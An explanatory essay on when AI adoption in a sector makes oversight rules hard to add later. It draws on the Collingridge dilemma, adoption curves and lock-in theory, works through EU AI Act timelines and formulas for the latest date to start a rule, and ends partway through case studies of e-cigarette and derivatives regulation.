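# Forecasting when AI adoption in a sector makes oversight hard to add later

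## The problem of regulating a technology before or after it spreads

Oversight of AI means any arrangement that lets an outside body learn about, check, correct or stop the use of an AI system. Registration, record-keeping, audits, approvals, human review and liability all count. A government can require oversight before a kind of system spreads through a sector, or retrofit it to systems already in use. Retrofitting usually costs more, sometimes so much more that nobody attempts it. A regulator therefore has to judge, for each sector, when the extra cost will arise and whether anyone can predict it.

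Suppose a firm buys an AI tool to score job applications, and a regulator wants an independent audit of how often the tool passes men and women, or members of different ethnic groups. Before the purchase, the firm can arrange this mostly through the contract, which can require the vendor to keep every score, log each change to the model and give an auditor access. If the vendor refuses, the firm can buy elsewhere or have its recruiters keep reading CVs. Five years later, those recruiters have left, the firm uses the scores to schedule interviews, the vendor has replaced the model several times without keeping old versions, and nobody has recorded what happened to the applicants the tool rejected. An audit is still possible, but the firm must first rebuild the records and renegotiate its contract with a vendor it now depends on.

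The European Union chose to regulate AI before it spreads in its AI Act. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) lists CV-screening tools among the Act's high-risk systems, which require a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) before deployment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, he argues that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain,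 but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Chesterman notes in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission of 1906 studied the risks of motor cars and thought the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

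Carelessness probably does not explain what the commission missed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only as people build them into products, deploy them widely and make them part of social and economic life. A technology's spread makes it harder to control, but also produces much of the knowledge regulators are waiting for.

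The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Chesterman points out that the law prohibits discrimination by race or gender even where it would be efficient on some other measure, so regulators could know to look for this harm before AI screening spread. They did not know how often the tools would discriminate, or how. Croy makes the general point with the electric car of 1990, whose consequences people could forecast far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. He thinks many technologies, perhaps most, fall somewhere between the extremes of complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. If he is right, forecasting has some use in that middle period.

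Collingridge did not say how to identify the point at which a technology becomes hard to control. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify assumptions about time, knowledge and power beneath the dilemma, and remark that he "is not very specific" about what "early" and "late" mean. A regulator who has to pick a year needs more precise definitions.

### Collingridge's remedies

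Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's consequences were bound to fail, and that it was better to make later correction easy. People who cite his dilemma often leave this out, and readers come away thinking that he wanted strict rules as early as possible. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

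He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage that they can then undo at small expense. He regarded choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping other options open, as equivalent to choosing decisions that are easy to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since a wrong choice then wastes less. He thought monitoring should continue for as long as debate was possible, and should cover technologies that had already become hard to change.

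The firm with the screening tool could follow this advice without correctly predicting the harm in advance. It could sign for one year at a time, store the scores in a format that a rival vendor can read, and have recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. The sample would show where the recruiters and the tool disagree, and reading it would keep some staff practised at assessing CVs.

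Collingridge also listed warning signs of technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew them from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. A firm that buys a software subscription sees few of these signs. More of them appear if most employers in a sector rent from the same few vendors, but a buyer could not see that shared dependence from its own contract.

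Collingridge describes a "hedging circle" that makes technology harder to control. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. A confident forecast that every employer will soon use AI to screen job applicants could work the same way, if employers buy the tools because they believe the forecast.

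Croy's main objection is that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much in its early days. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Without an estimate, a developer advised to take the most correctable path does not know how much to spend on correctability, and the mistakes it guards against may turn out to be trivial. Liebert and Schmidt add that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could mean no new technologies at all. Croy asks only that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct. The cost objection seems strong against keeping a full human screening department in reserve, but it is much weaker against log-keeping and contract terms, because a buyer can get a quote for those before signing.

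### How a technology spreads

Assigning dates to "early" and "late" requires knowing how use of a technology grows. The adoption rate is the share of a defined group, such as firms, hospitals or hiring decisions, in which a technology is used in a defined way at a given time. Plotted over the years, this rate forms the adoption curve, which is usually S-shaped, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

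The classic study of how a technology spreads is about hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing genetically unlike plants. Hybrid seed yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed, yet American farmers adopted it at very different times and speeds. To find out why, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to records from states and smaller crop districts. He summarized the differences between places with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose and the level at which it stopped. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, presented the results to readers of *Science*.

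Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. The South started later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, seed companies went first to the places that promised the most profit, and good southern hybrids began to appear only in the mid-1940s. A low adoption rate can therefore mean that users are unwilling, or that nobody has yet made a version that suits them. In the second case, adoption can rise abruptly once one appears.

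The speed of adoption also varied, and Griliches explained much of the variation by how much a farmer stood to gain. On his scale, a slope of 1.0 means that hybrids went from 12 to 88 percent of the corn land in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means they took eight.

The ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens. By 1959 it was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use settled at roughly 30 to 60 percent because yields were so poor that hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches expected ceilings to shift with better hybrids and changes in the corn market, but a fixed ceiling fitted the data well in all but the most marginal areas.

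On the logistic curve that Griliches used, adoption grows fastest at the inflection point, which falls at half the ceiling. Growth therefore starts to slow at 20 percent in a district where adoption will level off at 40 percent, but it is still speeding up at 20 percent in a district heading for 100 percent. A single survey showing 20 percent adoption would not distinguish the two districts.

A technology does not necessarily become hard to control at the inflection point of its adoption curve (the halfway mark on a logistic curve), although people sometimes use the term that way. An audit requirement might become expensive long before half the eventual buyers have bought if the first buyers threw away their records, or stay cheap after everyone has bought if vendors kept good logs from the start.

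The choice of what to count also changes the adoption curve. In Iowa, almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids on the first try, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed exceeded the share of corn land planted with it. Similarly, the share of employers who have tried AI screening can exceed the share of applications that AI screens.

Sociologists have studied the same curve by asking who adopts when. Everett Rogers gave the best-known answer in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. The third edition (Rogers, 1983) sorts adopters into five groups by how far their date of adoption falls from the average.

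| Group | Share of adopters | Running total | Typical character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Seek out risk and can absorb a loss |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Peers ask them for advice |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Deliberate for some time, seldom lead |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Move under economic need or peer pressure |
| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Judge by past practice, often with few resources |

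Rogers warns that these groups are ideal types with no sharp breaks between them, and that the scheme does not cover cases where adoption is still incomplete. The second limit is serious for regulators because the groups' boundaries depend on the average date of adoption, which nobody knows until the spread is nearly over. A claim that AI hiring tools have reached "the early majority" therefore relies on a guess about how many employers will eventually adopt them.

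One of Rogers's findings is more useful while a technology is still spreading. Earlier adopters tend to have larger farms or companies, a pattern that was clear in interviews with 1,207 Brazilian farmers in 1966. If large employers buy AI screening tools first, the share of job applicants whom AI assesses will rise well ahead of the share of firms that use it, and a survey that counts firms will understate how far AI screening has spread.

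### Three questions for a regulator

The first question is whether anyone can define the lock-in point, the date after which a particular oversight requirement becomes much harder to add. Collingridge left it vague, and the date probably differs between requirements, since the obstacles to adding a duty to keep logs are different from the obstacles to adding a duty to get approval before sale.

It is unclear whether anyone can forecast when AI adoption will make oversight hard to add. Griliches had more than two decades of records on hybrid corn, and in many districts its spread was already complete. Fitting a curve to completed adoption is much easier than extending one from its first few points, and even a perfect adoption curve would not by itself show when oversight becomes much harder to add.

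A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough for the regulator to act on it. Suppose a rule takes three years from the decision to act until it works in practice, and surveys show a jump in use a year after it happens. The regulator then needs at least four years' warning. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1.0 per year, adoption rises from 12 to 88 percent in that time.

People who accept the dilemma as a description still disagree about what follows from it. Some doubt that technologies become as fixed as it implies. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of technology, Adam Thierer argues that history has too many counterexamples for strict technological determinism to hold. He expects societies to keep adapting and muddling through. He also reads the dilemma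 as an implicit case for controlling technologies in advance, and complains that people who make that case rarely offer a detailed plan. That complaint applies more to some of Collingridge's followers than to Collingridge himself, who favored reversible decisions.

Others worry mainly about harm from early rules. Chesterman's example is the 2001 US limits on stem cell research, after which American researchers in the field fell behind those abroad. Currie and colleagues, by contrast, expect that without rules that adapt as AI spreads, there will be public backlash and then laws that restrict too much. Their example of rules trailing adoption is ChatGPT, released in late 2022. People were already using it in education, law and healthcare when Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns.

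## Defining the point of lock-in and the latest date to start a rule

A regulator can put a date on Collingridge's "late" by comparing what a requirement costs firms that build it into their first system (C₀) with what it costs to retrofit the same requirement at a later date t (C(t)). The lock-in point is the earliest t at which C(t) > k × C₀, where k is a chosen multiple.

Suppose a full log of an AI screening tool's scores adds €5,000 to an employer's first contract, and the regulator sets k, the cost multiple that marks lock-in, at 5. Logging then locks in when a typical employer would have to pay more than €25,000 for the same log. No value of k is correct, but the choice hardly matters if the cost jumps. If it goes from €8,000 to €60,000 in the month when the vendor retires the only version of its software that could export scores, any k from 2 to 11 gives the same month. If the cost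 instead rises by 10 percent a year, raising k from 3 to 5 delays the lock-in date by more than five years, and the regulator would do better to use a range of values for k.

### What makes oversight expensive to add later

A firm can't recover money it has already spent on a system, so it compares the running cost of the old system with the full cost of a new one. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, treat this as an ordinary and harmless kind of lock-in. A firm with a screening tool that costs €20,000 a year to run will keep it if an auditable one costs €15,000 a year to run and another €10,000 a year to buy and install. If the firm owned neither tool and both cost the same to buy and install, it would choose the auditable one.

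A hiring tool is harder to change once it is integrated with other systems. If it feeds its scores to the interview calendar, the payroll system and the careers website, any change to the tool may require changes to all three. The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). At the start of the 1880s the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers soon offered layouts that David considers more sensible. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its inventors designed it around Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that most offices owned, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the following decade the main makers of rival machines began to offer it too.

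During those years, typewriters were getting cheaper to convert to a different keyboard but typists were not getting cheaper to retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. A regulator who considers only the cost of changing the software could underestimate the cost of adding oversight to AI, because changing the habits and routines people have formed around it may cost more.

Network effects arise when a technology is worth more to each user the more others use it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to one railway when more of the railways it connects with use the same gauge. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how such effects can let chance decide which competing technology wins, using a model he first set out in the working paper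 *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves with every purchase. To a buyer who prefers B, A is worth a + sM and B is worth b + sN, where b is larger than a, M and N count the earlier purchases of A and B, and s is the gain from each purchase. This buyer chooses A instead once A's lead, M − N, exceeds (b − a)/s. Buyers who prefer A will choose B if B gets far enough ahead. Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once the lead crosses either threshold, every later buyer chooses the same technology.

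If a buyer's own preference counts for as much as ten earlier purchases, a lead of 11 purchases locks the market in to the leading product. Chance produces a lead that large after 121 purchases on average, whether the market will eventually have ten thousand buyers or a million. After that, the subsidy needed to win back the next buyer grows with every sale. Arthur concluded that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

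Dependence on a few vendors can make oversight harder to add later, even without any network effect. An employer who rents a screening tool usually cannot open the model, so an auditor gets access only if the vendor agrees, and threatening to switch vendors doesn't help if the others refuse too. But having few vendors can also make oversight easier to add, because one software update reaches all of a vendor's customers at once. The net effect depends on whether the regulator has legal power over the vendors. If it can act only against employers, having few vendors makes oversight harder.

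Human review needs people who can do the work without the tool. David noted that few employers had reason to pay for retraining typists, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. The US Navy ran the retraining experiments, in wartime. Employers have equally little reason to keep recruiters practised at judging CVs unaided. If a fifth of a firm's recruiters leave each year and their replacements learn to judge CVs only with the tool's scores, about a third of the original skilled staff remain after five years.

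Missing records are the only obstacle that money cannot fix. A firm can start logging at any time, but it cannot find out how a model it deleted in 2025 would have scored the people it turned away in 2024. If a harm takes three years to show up, the new log will also be of little use for the first three years.

Lawmakers can also create lock-in by protecting systems already in use, as the EU AI Act does in Article 111(2). The original text (SpringLex, 2024) exempted most high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 unless their designs later changed significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied the cut-off to the postponed start of the high-risk duties, which is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV screeners. A CV screener that first goes on sale in January 2027 is therefore exempt until its design changes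 significantly, whereas the original text would have required it to comply from its first day.

The exemption covers a whole type and model. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units as long as it doesn't change the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. How many private systems stay exempt will depend on how often vendors redesign them. A vendor that overhauls its product every few months will probably lose the exemption quickly, so the clause gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

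Finally, every new user is one more party who may object to a rule. For example, from February 2025 the AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026 legislators softened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, citing what firms had told them about the burden, especially on smaller companies. The firms may well have been right, and consultation is a normal part of making law. But firms that already use AI have compliance costs to cite and staff and trade associations to raise them, while people whom a system may wrongly reject in three years' time do not yet know that the rule affects them.

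### How often lock-in does harm

Economists disagree about how much of this is a real problem. David called QWERTY the wrong system, citing as his main evidence Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also found that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient solutions to their users' needs.

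In their later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people tend to confuse. An early choice may last without doing any harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. It may turn out to be a costly mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time. Or it may be a mistake that people could feasibly have avoided, or could still correct at a profit, but have not. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but think the third, the only failure that a better arrangement could have prevented, is rare.

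Liebowitz and Margolis argue that someone can profit from preventing an avoidable mistake. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, and every buyer chooses A, although B would be better for everyone once enough people had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B, such as a patent holder, could pay the first buyers to choose it. They calculate that, with 100 buyers expected, a sole owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on such payments and a sole owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win.

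They also cite video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was ahead, mainly because its tapes ran longer. Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether market participants stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their 2009 article.

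This is good evidence against assuming that an early lead is permanent. It applies less well to oversight, because the argument depends on someone being able to profit from the better outcome. The owner of a better tape format can profit by winning customers. But an audit of a screening tool would mostly benefit rejected applicants, who never buy the tool, so no vendor can use their gains to pay early adopters. An employer may also prefer not to learn what the audit would find. Liebowitz and Margolis mention missing markets and people's inability to coordinate among the reasons other economists give for expecting harmful lock-in. Harmful lock-in is therefore probably more common for oversight than for keyboards or tape formats, although neither side of this debate set out to study oversight.

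The distinction between unforeseeable and avoidable mistakes is still useful to regulators. If nobody could have known of a harm when firms bought their systems, no earlier rule could have targeted it, and only general measures such as logging would have helped. In hiring, the law already forbade discrimination, so an employer that signed a contract without audit rights made something closer to an avoidable mistake. Proving that a mistake was avoidable requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which David, in a later reply to his critics, granted is difficult.

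### Which kinds of oversight survive delay

The obstacles above affect some requirements more than others. The table ranks five kinds of oversight from easiest to hardest to retrofit. The order is a judgement based on the mechanisms, not on measurements.

| Kind of oversight | What a late start requires | What delay destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and logging | A list of systems in use; a vendor that can switch logging on | Records of the past |
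| Audit | Logs, test cases and access to the model | Evidence of how earlier versions behaved |
| Human review | Staff who can judge cases unaided, with time to do it | Skilled staff and the working hours firms once set aside |
| Approval before use | Standards, an approving body and power over systems in use | The chance to refuse before anyone depends on the system |
| Redesign or withdrawal | A substitute that works | The old method and the people who ran it |

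Registration costs about the same in any year, since a firm only has to report what it has. Delay weakens an audit more, but an auditor without logs can still send a live tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity and compare the scores. That would show how the tool behaves today, but not whom it turned away last year.

When human review becomes hard to add depends on how much of it the rule demands. If each application takes ten minutes to read, a firm that receives 200,000 a year would need about 33,000 hours to read them all, the work of about twenty full-time recruiters. Reading a random 1 percent would take about 330 hours. A firm that dismissed its screening staff five years ago could manage the 1 percent sample but would probably fight a rule that required it to read every application.

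Approval ranks low because refusing a tool that is already in use has the same effect as withdrawing it. An authority that examines a tool after half the sector has adopted it must either approve it or order employers to stop using it, and the expected disruption from such an order will influence the decision.

But withdrawal is not always expensive. The AI Act's prohibitions cover systems already on the market as well as new ones. In July 2026 legislators added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, citing the widespread use of such systems as a reason. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Few lawful businesses depend on those images, and a provider that runs its system through its own website can add filters for all users at once. The high cost in the bottom row of the table applies to systems that hospitals, employers or banks have come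 to need.

The grace periods in EU law follow roughly the same order as the table. Providers already selling systems that generate text, images or sound had four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output as artificial. Providers of general-purpose models (those usable for many different tasks) that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Most private high-risk systems have no final date. These periods reflect bargaining as well as cost, so they are weak evidence for the ranking.

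The European Commission lists documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness among the high-risk requirements, and Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempts older systems from the whole set. Documentation is cheap to retrofit, but because the exemption bundles it with the expensive requirements, older systems are exempt from it too.

A sector therefore has several lock-in points. For AI in hiring, it may be too late to require approval years before it is too late to require audits, and it may never be too late to require registration.

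### Lock-in and the fastest growth

None of these dates needs to fall near the inflection point. In a hypothetical sector, AI adoption follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1.0 per year and a ceiling of 80 percent, and it grows fastest in January 2030, when it reaches 40 percent. In January 2027 it is just under 4 percent. One vendor supplies nearly all of these first users, its product stores no individual scores, and the makers of calendar and payroll software build their products to fit it. Each later buyer then has a reason to choose the same vendor or copy its format. A rule requiring a stored score for every applicant would already mean rebuilding several linked products, so logging practices could lock in three years before the inflection point, when a survey of the sector would show very little AI use.

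The QWERTY keyboard followed a similar pattern. David dates its lock-in to the mid-1890s, when the typewriter boom was already under way. But he thinks the outcome was decided by a very slender lead that QWERTY gained through its early link with Remington, when only a few thousand machines existed. QWERTY then became locked in largely because buyers expected others to choose it.

Lock-in can also come long after rapid growth. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and generative AI was in very wide use by August 2026, when the EU's marking duty took effect. Legislators still judged four months enough for existing providers to adapt. That is an estimate of the effort required, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a provider that runs the model on its own computers, where one software change marks every user's output. Such a provider could probably add marking with similar effort years later,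 well after growth had slowed.

Lock-in comes much sooner for the same duty when anyone can download a model's weights. Each download before the rule starts adds a copy that the provider cannot update. The latest date to start the rule for these models depends on when the popular versions came out, which an adoption curve for generative AI as a whole would not show.

### The latest start date

A regulator who has a lock-in point for a particular requirement can count backwards from it:

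latest start date = lock-in point − lead time − detection delay

In the earlier example, a rule started to work three years after the decision to act (the lead time), and surveys showed a jump in adoption a year late (the detection delay). If lock-in for human review comes in December 2028, the latest start date is four years earlier, in December 2024. A jump in adoption after that month cannot prompt a rule in time, because the regulator would learn of it after December 2025 and the rule would start to work after December 2028.

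December 2025 is also the latest date for a regulator who starts a rule without waiting for any change in adoption, since there is then no detection delay. In this example, waiting for survey evidence adds one year.

Three years is optimistic for a new law covering many sectors. The AI Act's dates are a better guide. European Parliament Research lists most of them in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026.

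| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Original start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Current start for the same systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Original start for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 6 years 3 months |
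| Current start for the same systems | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

A lack of technical standards caused much of the postponement. Under the Act, authorities presume that a firm complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the EU then publishes. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. National governments were also late to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

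The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, the EU split the postponement off from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the original deadline. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The briefing adds that the extension does not materially reduce the work businesses must do. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time.

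Even 2027 may be too early an end point. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that enforcement can in practice begin only once member states have set up their supervisory authorities. The count in the table also leaves out any preparation before April 2021. Six years and seven months is therefore a low estimate of how long the Act's high-risk duties will take to work in practice, even for stand-alone systems.

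With that figure in the formula, a lock-in point in December 2028 and a detection delay of one year give a latest start date of May 2021. That is a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act and a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Legislators had to begin on the basis of a forecast or general concern about risk, because no adoption survey could have prompted the Act in time for a requirement with a 2028 lock-in point.

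All the inputs are uncertain, and their errors add up. If the lock-in point is between December 2026 and December 2030, and the lead time is from 3 years to 6 years 7 months, the latest start date is between May 2019 and December 2026. Better adoption data would shorten the detection delay, which is the smallest term in this example.

The most demanding requirements tend to lock in early and take a long time to set up. Approval before use locks in early and needs standards, trained assessors and an authority, while registration locks in late and needs little more than a form and a database. For example, approval might reach lock-in in December 2027 and take six years to set up, while registration reaches lock-in in December 2034 and takes two. With a one-year detection delay, the latest start dates would be December 2020 for approval and December 2031 for registration, eleven years apart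 within one sector.

Lead times are much shorter once a framework law exists. The ban on non-consensual intimate images, which legislators passed as part of the postponement law, applied just over a year after the Commission proposed that law. The ban needed no new standards or approving bodies, and it amended an Act whose definitions were already in place. If a requirement has a lead time of one year, a detection delay of one year and a lock-in point in December 2028, its latest start date is December 2026. At the AI Act's original pace, the same requirement would have had to start by May 2021.

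## What happened with five earlier technologies

A regulator that misses its latest start date either did not notice in time that a technology was spreading, or noticed and did not act. Faster surveys help only with the first problem. Regulators that noticed and did not act usually lacked something else, such as legal power, political support or a rule ready to issue. Good records survive for e-cigarettes, financial derivatives, ride-hailing, the LIBOR interest rate and in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They show roughly how far adoption of each had gone when a regulator first considered acting, which indicator the regulator had, and the consequences of delay.

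### E-cigarettes in the United States

E-cigarettes reached American shops in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first treated them as unapproved drug devices and blocked imports, but in December 2010 a federal appeals court held that it could regulate most of them only as tobacco products. Under a 2009 law, the FDA first had to issue a rule extending its tobacco powers to them, and in April 2011 it announced that it would write one. Counter Tobacco's *FDA Releases Final Deeming Rule Regulating All Tobacco Products* dates the formal proposal to April 2014 and the final rule to May 2016. The rule took effect on 8 August 2016, more than five years after the announcement.

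The agency had a good indicator throughout in the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which asks middle- and high-school students what tobacco products they have used in the past 30 days. *Notes from the Field*, by Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, gives the high-school rates below for 2011, 2017 and 2018; ISHN's *FDA asserts reg authority over e-cigarettes, other products* gives the 2015 rate; NAQC's *E-cigarette Use among Middle and High School Students* (2020) gives the two after 2018; and *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*, by Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), gives the last.

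| Year | High-school students using e-cigarettes | What the government did that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | FDA announces that it will write a rule |
| 2015 | 16% | FDA is still finishing the rule |
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones its review of products on sale |
| 2018 | 20.8% | FDA sends over 1,300 warnings and fines to shops |
| 2019 | 27.5% | A court cancels the postponement |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Makers file their applications |
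| 2025 | 7.1% | FDA is still working through the applications |

E-cigarette use grew more than tenfold while FDA was preparing *Deeming Tobacco Products* (2016). The rule required makers to get authorisation for any product that had appeared since February 2007, but products already on sale in August 2016, including those that had caused the growth, could stay while their makers applied. Makers had up to two years to file the fullest kind of application, and FDA allowed itself one more year to decide. Its original proposal had set no end date for products under review. Twenty-four health and medical organisations objected that companies could go on selling unreviewed, addictive products in ways that appealed to young people. FDA partly agreed and added the one-year limit.

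FDA abandoned that limit in August 2017. New guidance moved the deadline for e-cigarette applications to August 2022 and let the products stay on the market in the meantime, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) reported. The agency wanted to keep e-cigarettes available to smokers who might switch to them, and the newest survey results, for 2016, showed youth use falling.

Retail sales of JUUL, by contrast, rose about sevenfold between 2016 and 2017. JUUL, a small device shaped like a USB flash drive, had gone on sale in 2015, early enough to benefit from the grace period. Shop scanners recorded the increase as it happened, but federal researchers did not publish their analysis until October 2018. The school survey introduced its questions with eight example brands that did not include JUUL, so it may have missed JUUL users who did not think of the device as an e-cigarette.

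Even so, the survey caught the jump in 2018, when high-school use rose 78 percent in a year. Cullen and colleagues thought devices like JUUL were the likely cause. The agencies published the result in November 2018, months earlier than usual, according to DrBicuspid's *CDC: Teen e-cigarette use rose sharply from 2017*. The 2017 results had not come out until June 2018. The August 2017 postponement therefore rested partly on a failure to detect the change, since the survey still described the market before JUUL took off. That failure is a weaker excuse for the years from 2011 to 2016.

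In May 2019 a federal judge cancelled the postponement because FDA had skipped the public comment that the law requires (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). The court set new deadlines, and by September 2020 companies had filed applications for more than six million products. FDA was supposed to finish reviewing them within a year. Instead, FDA told the court that reviews of the most popular products would last until June 2023, nearly two years past the deadline, according to the American Lung Association's *In Yet Another Delay that Leaves Kids at Risk* (2022).

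The FDA struggled to refuse products that were already on sale. It ordered JUUL off the market in June 2022, suspended the order within two weeks, and authorised JUUL in 2025, ten years after its launch. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, calling them a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a backlog so large that the agency routinely misses its statutory deadline.

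The standard for approval has also changed. FDA used to require makers of flavoured products to show that they helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. In May 2026, FDA (2026) authorised four products from the company Glas, including its first fruit flavours. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, found from an agency memo that the Glas flavours had not met that standard. FDA reasoned that they did not need to, because users must unlock each device, which made young people unlikely to use it. That month it also issued guidelines that let companies launch some products before full review. According to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the guidelines only the night before.

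By 2025, youth vaping had fallen to about a quarter of its 2019 peak, after Congress raised the minimum purchase age to 21, FDA acted against flavoured cartridges, and the pandemic closed schools. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes. It is also uncertain whether an earlier review would have prevented the peak, since FDA eventually decided that JUUL could stay on the market. The lasting damage was to the approval system. Among students who vaped in 2025, 64 percent had used Geek Bar, which FDA had not then authorised, and Seaman Jones and colleagues note that companies keep illegally introducing new brands and flavours.

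### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a company will default. Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees futures markets, exempted many over-the-counter derivatives from its rules.

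In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, reopened the question of whether to regulate over-the-counter derivatives. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, which an agency issues before it has proposed anything. It invited comment on whether the market needed measures such as record-keeping, reporting to the regulator, and capital to cover losses. Born was asking mainly about the less expensive forms of oversight.

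On the day Born announced it, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission declared "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and said they were prepared to seek legislation. They had a real argument, because if the contracts were legally futures, courts might refuse to enforce existing ones, and merely raising the question could alarm market participants. By July the Treasury had drafted a bill, which Born told senators would prevent her agency from acting (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

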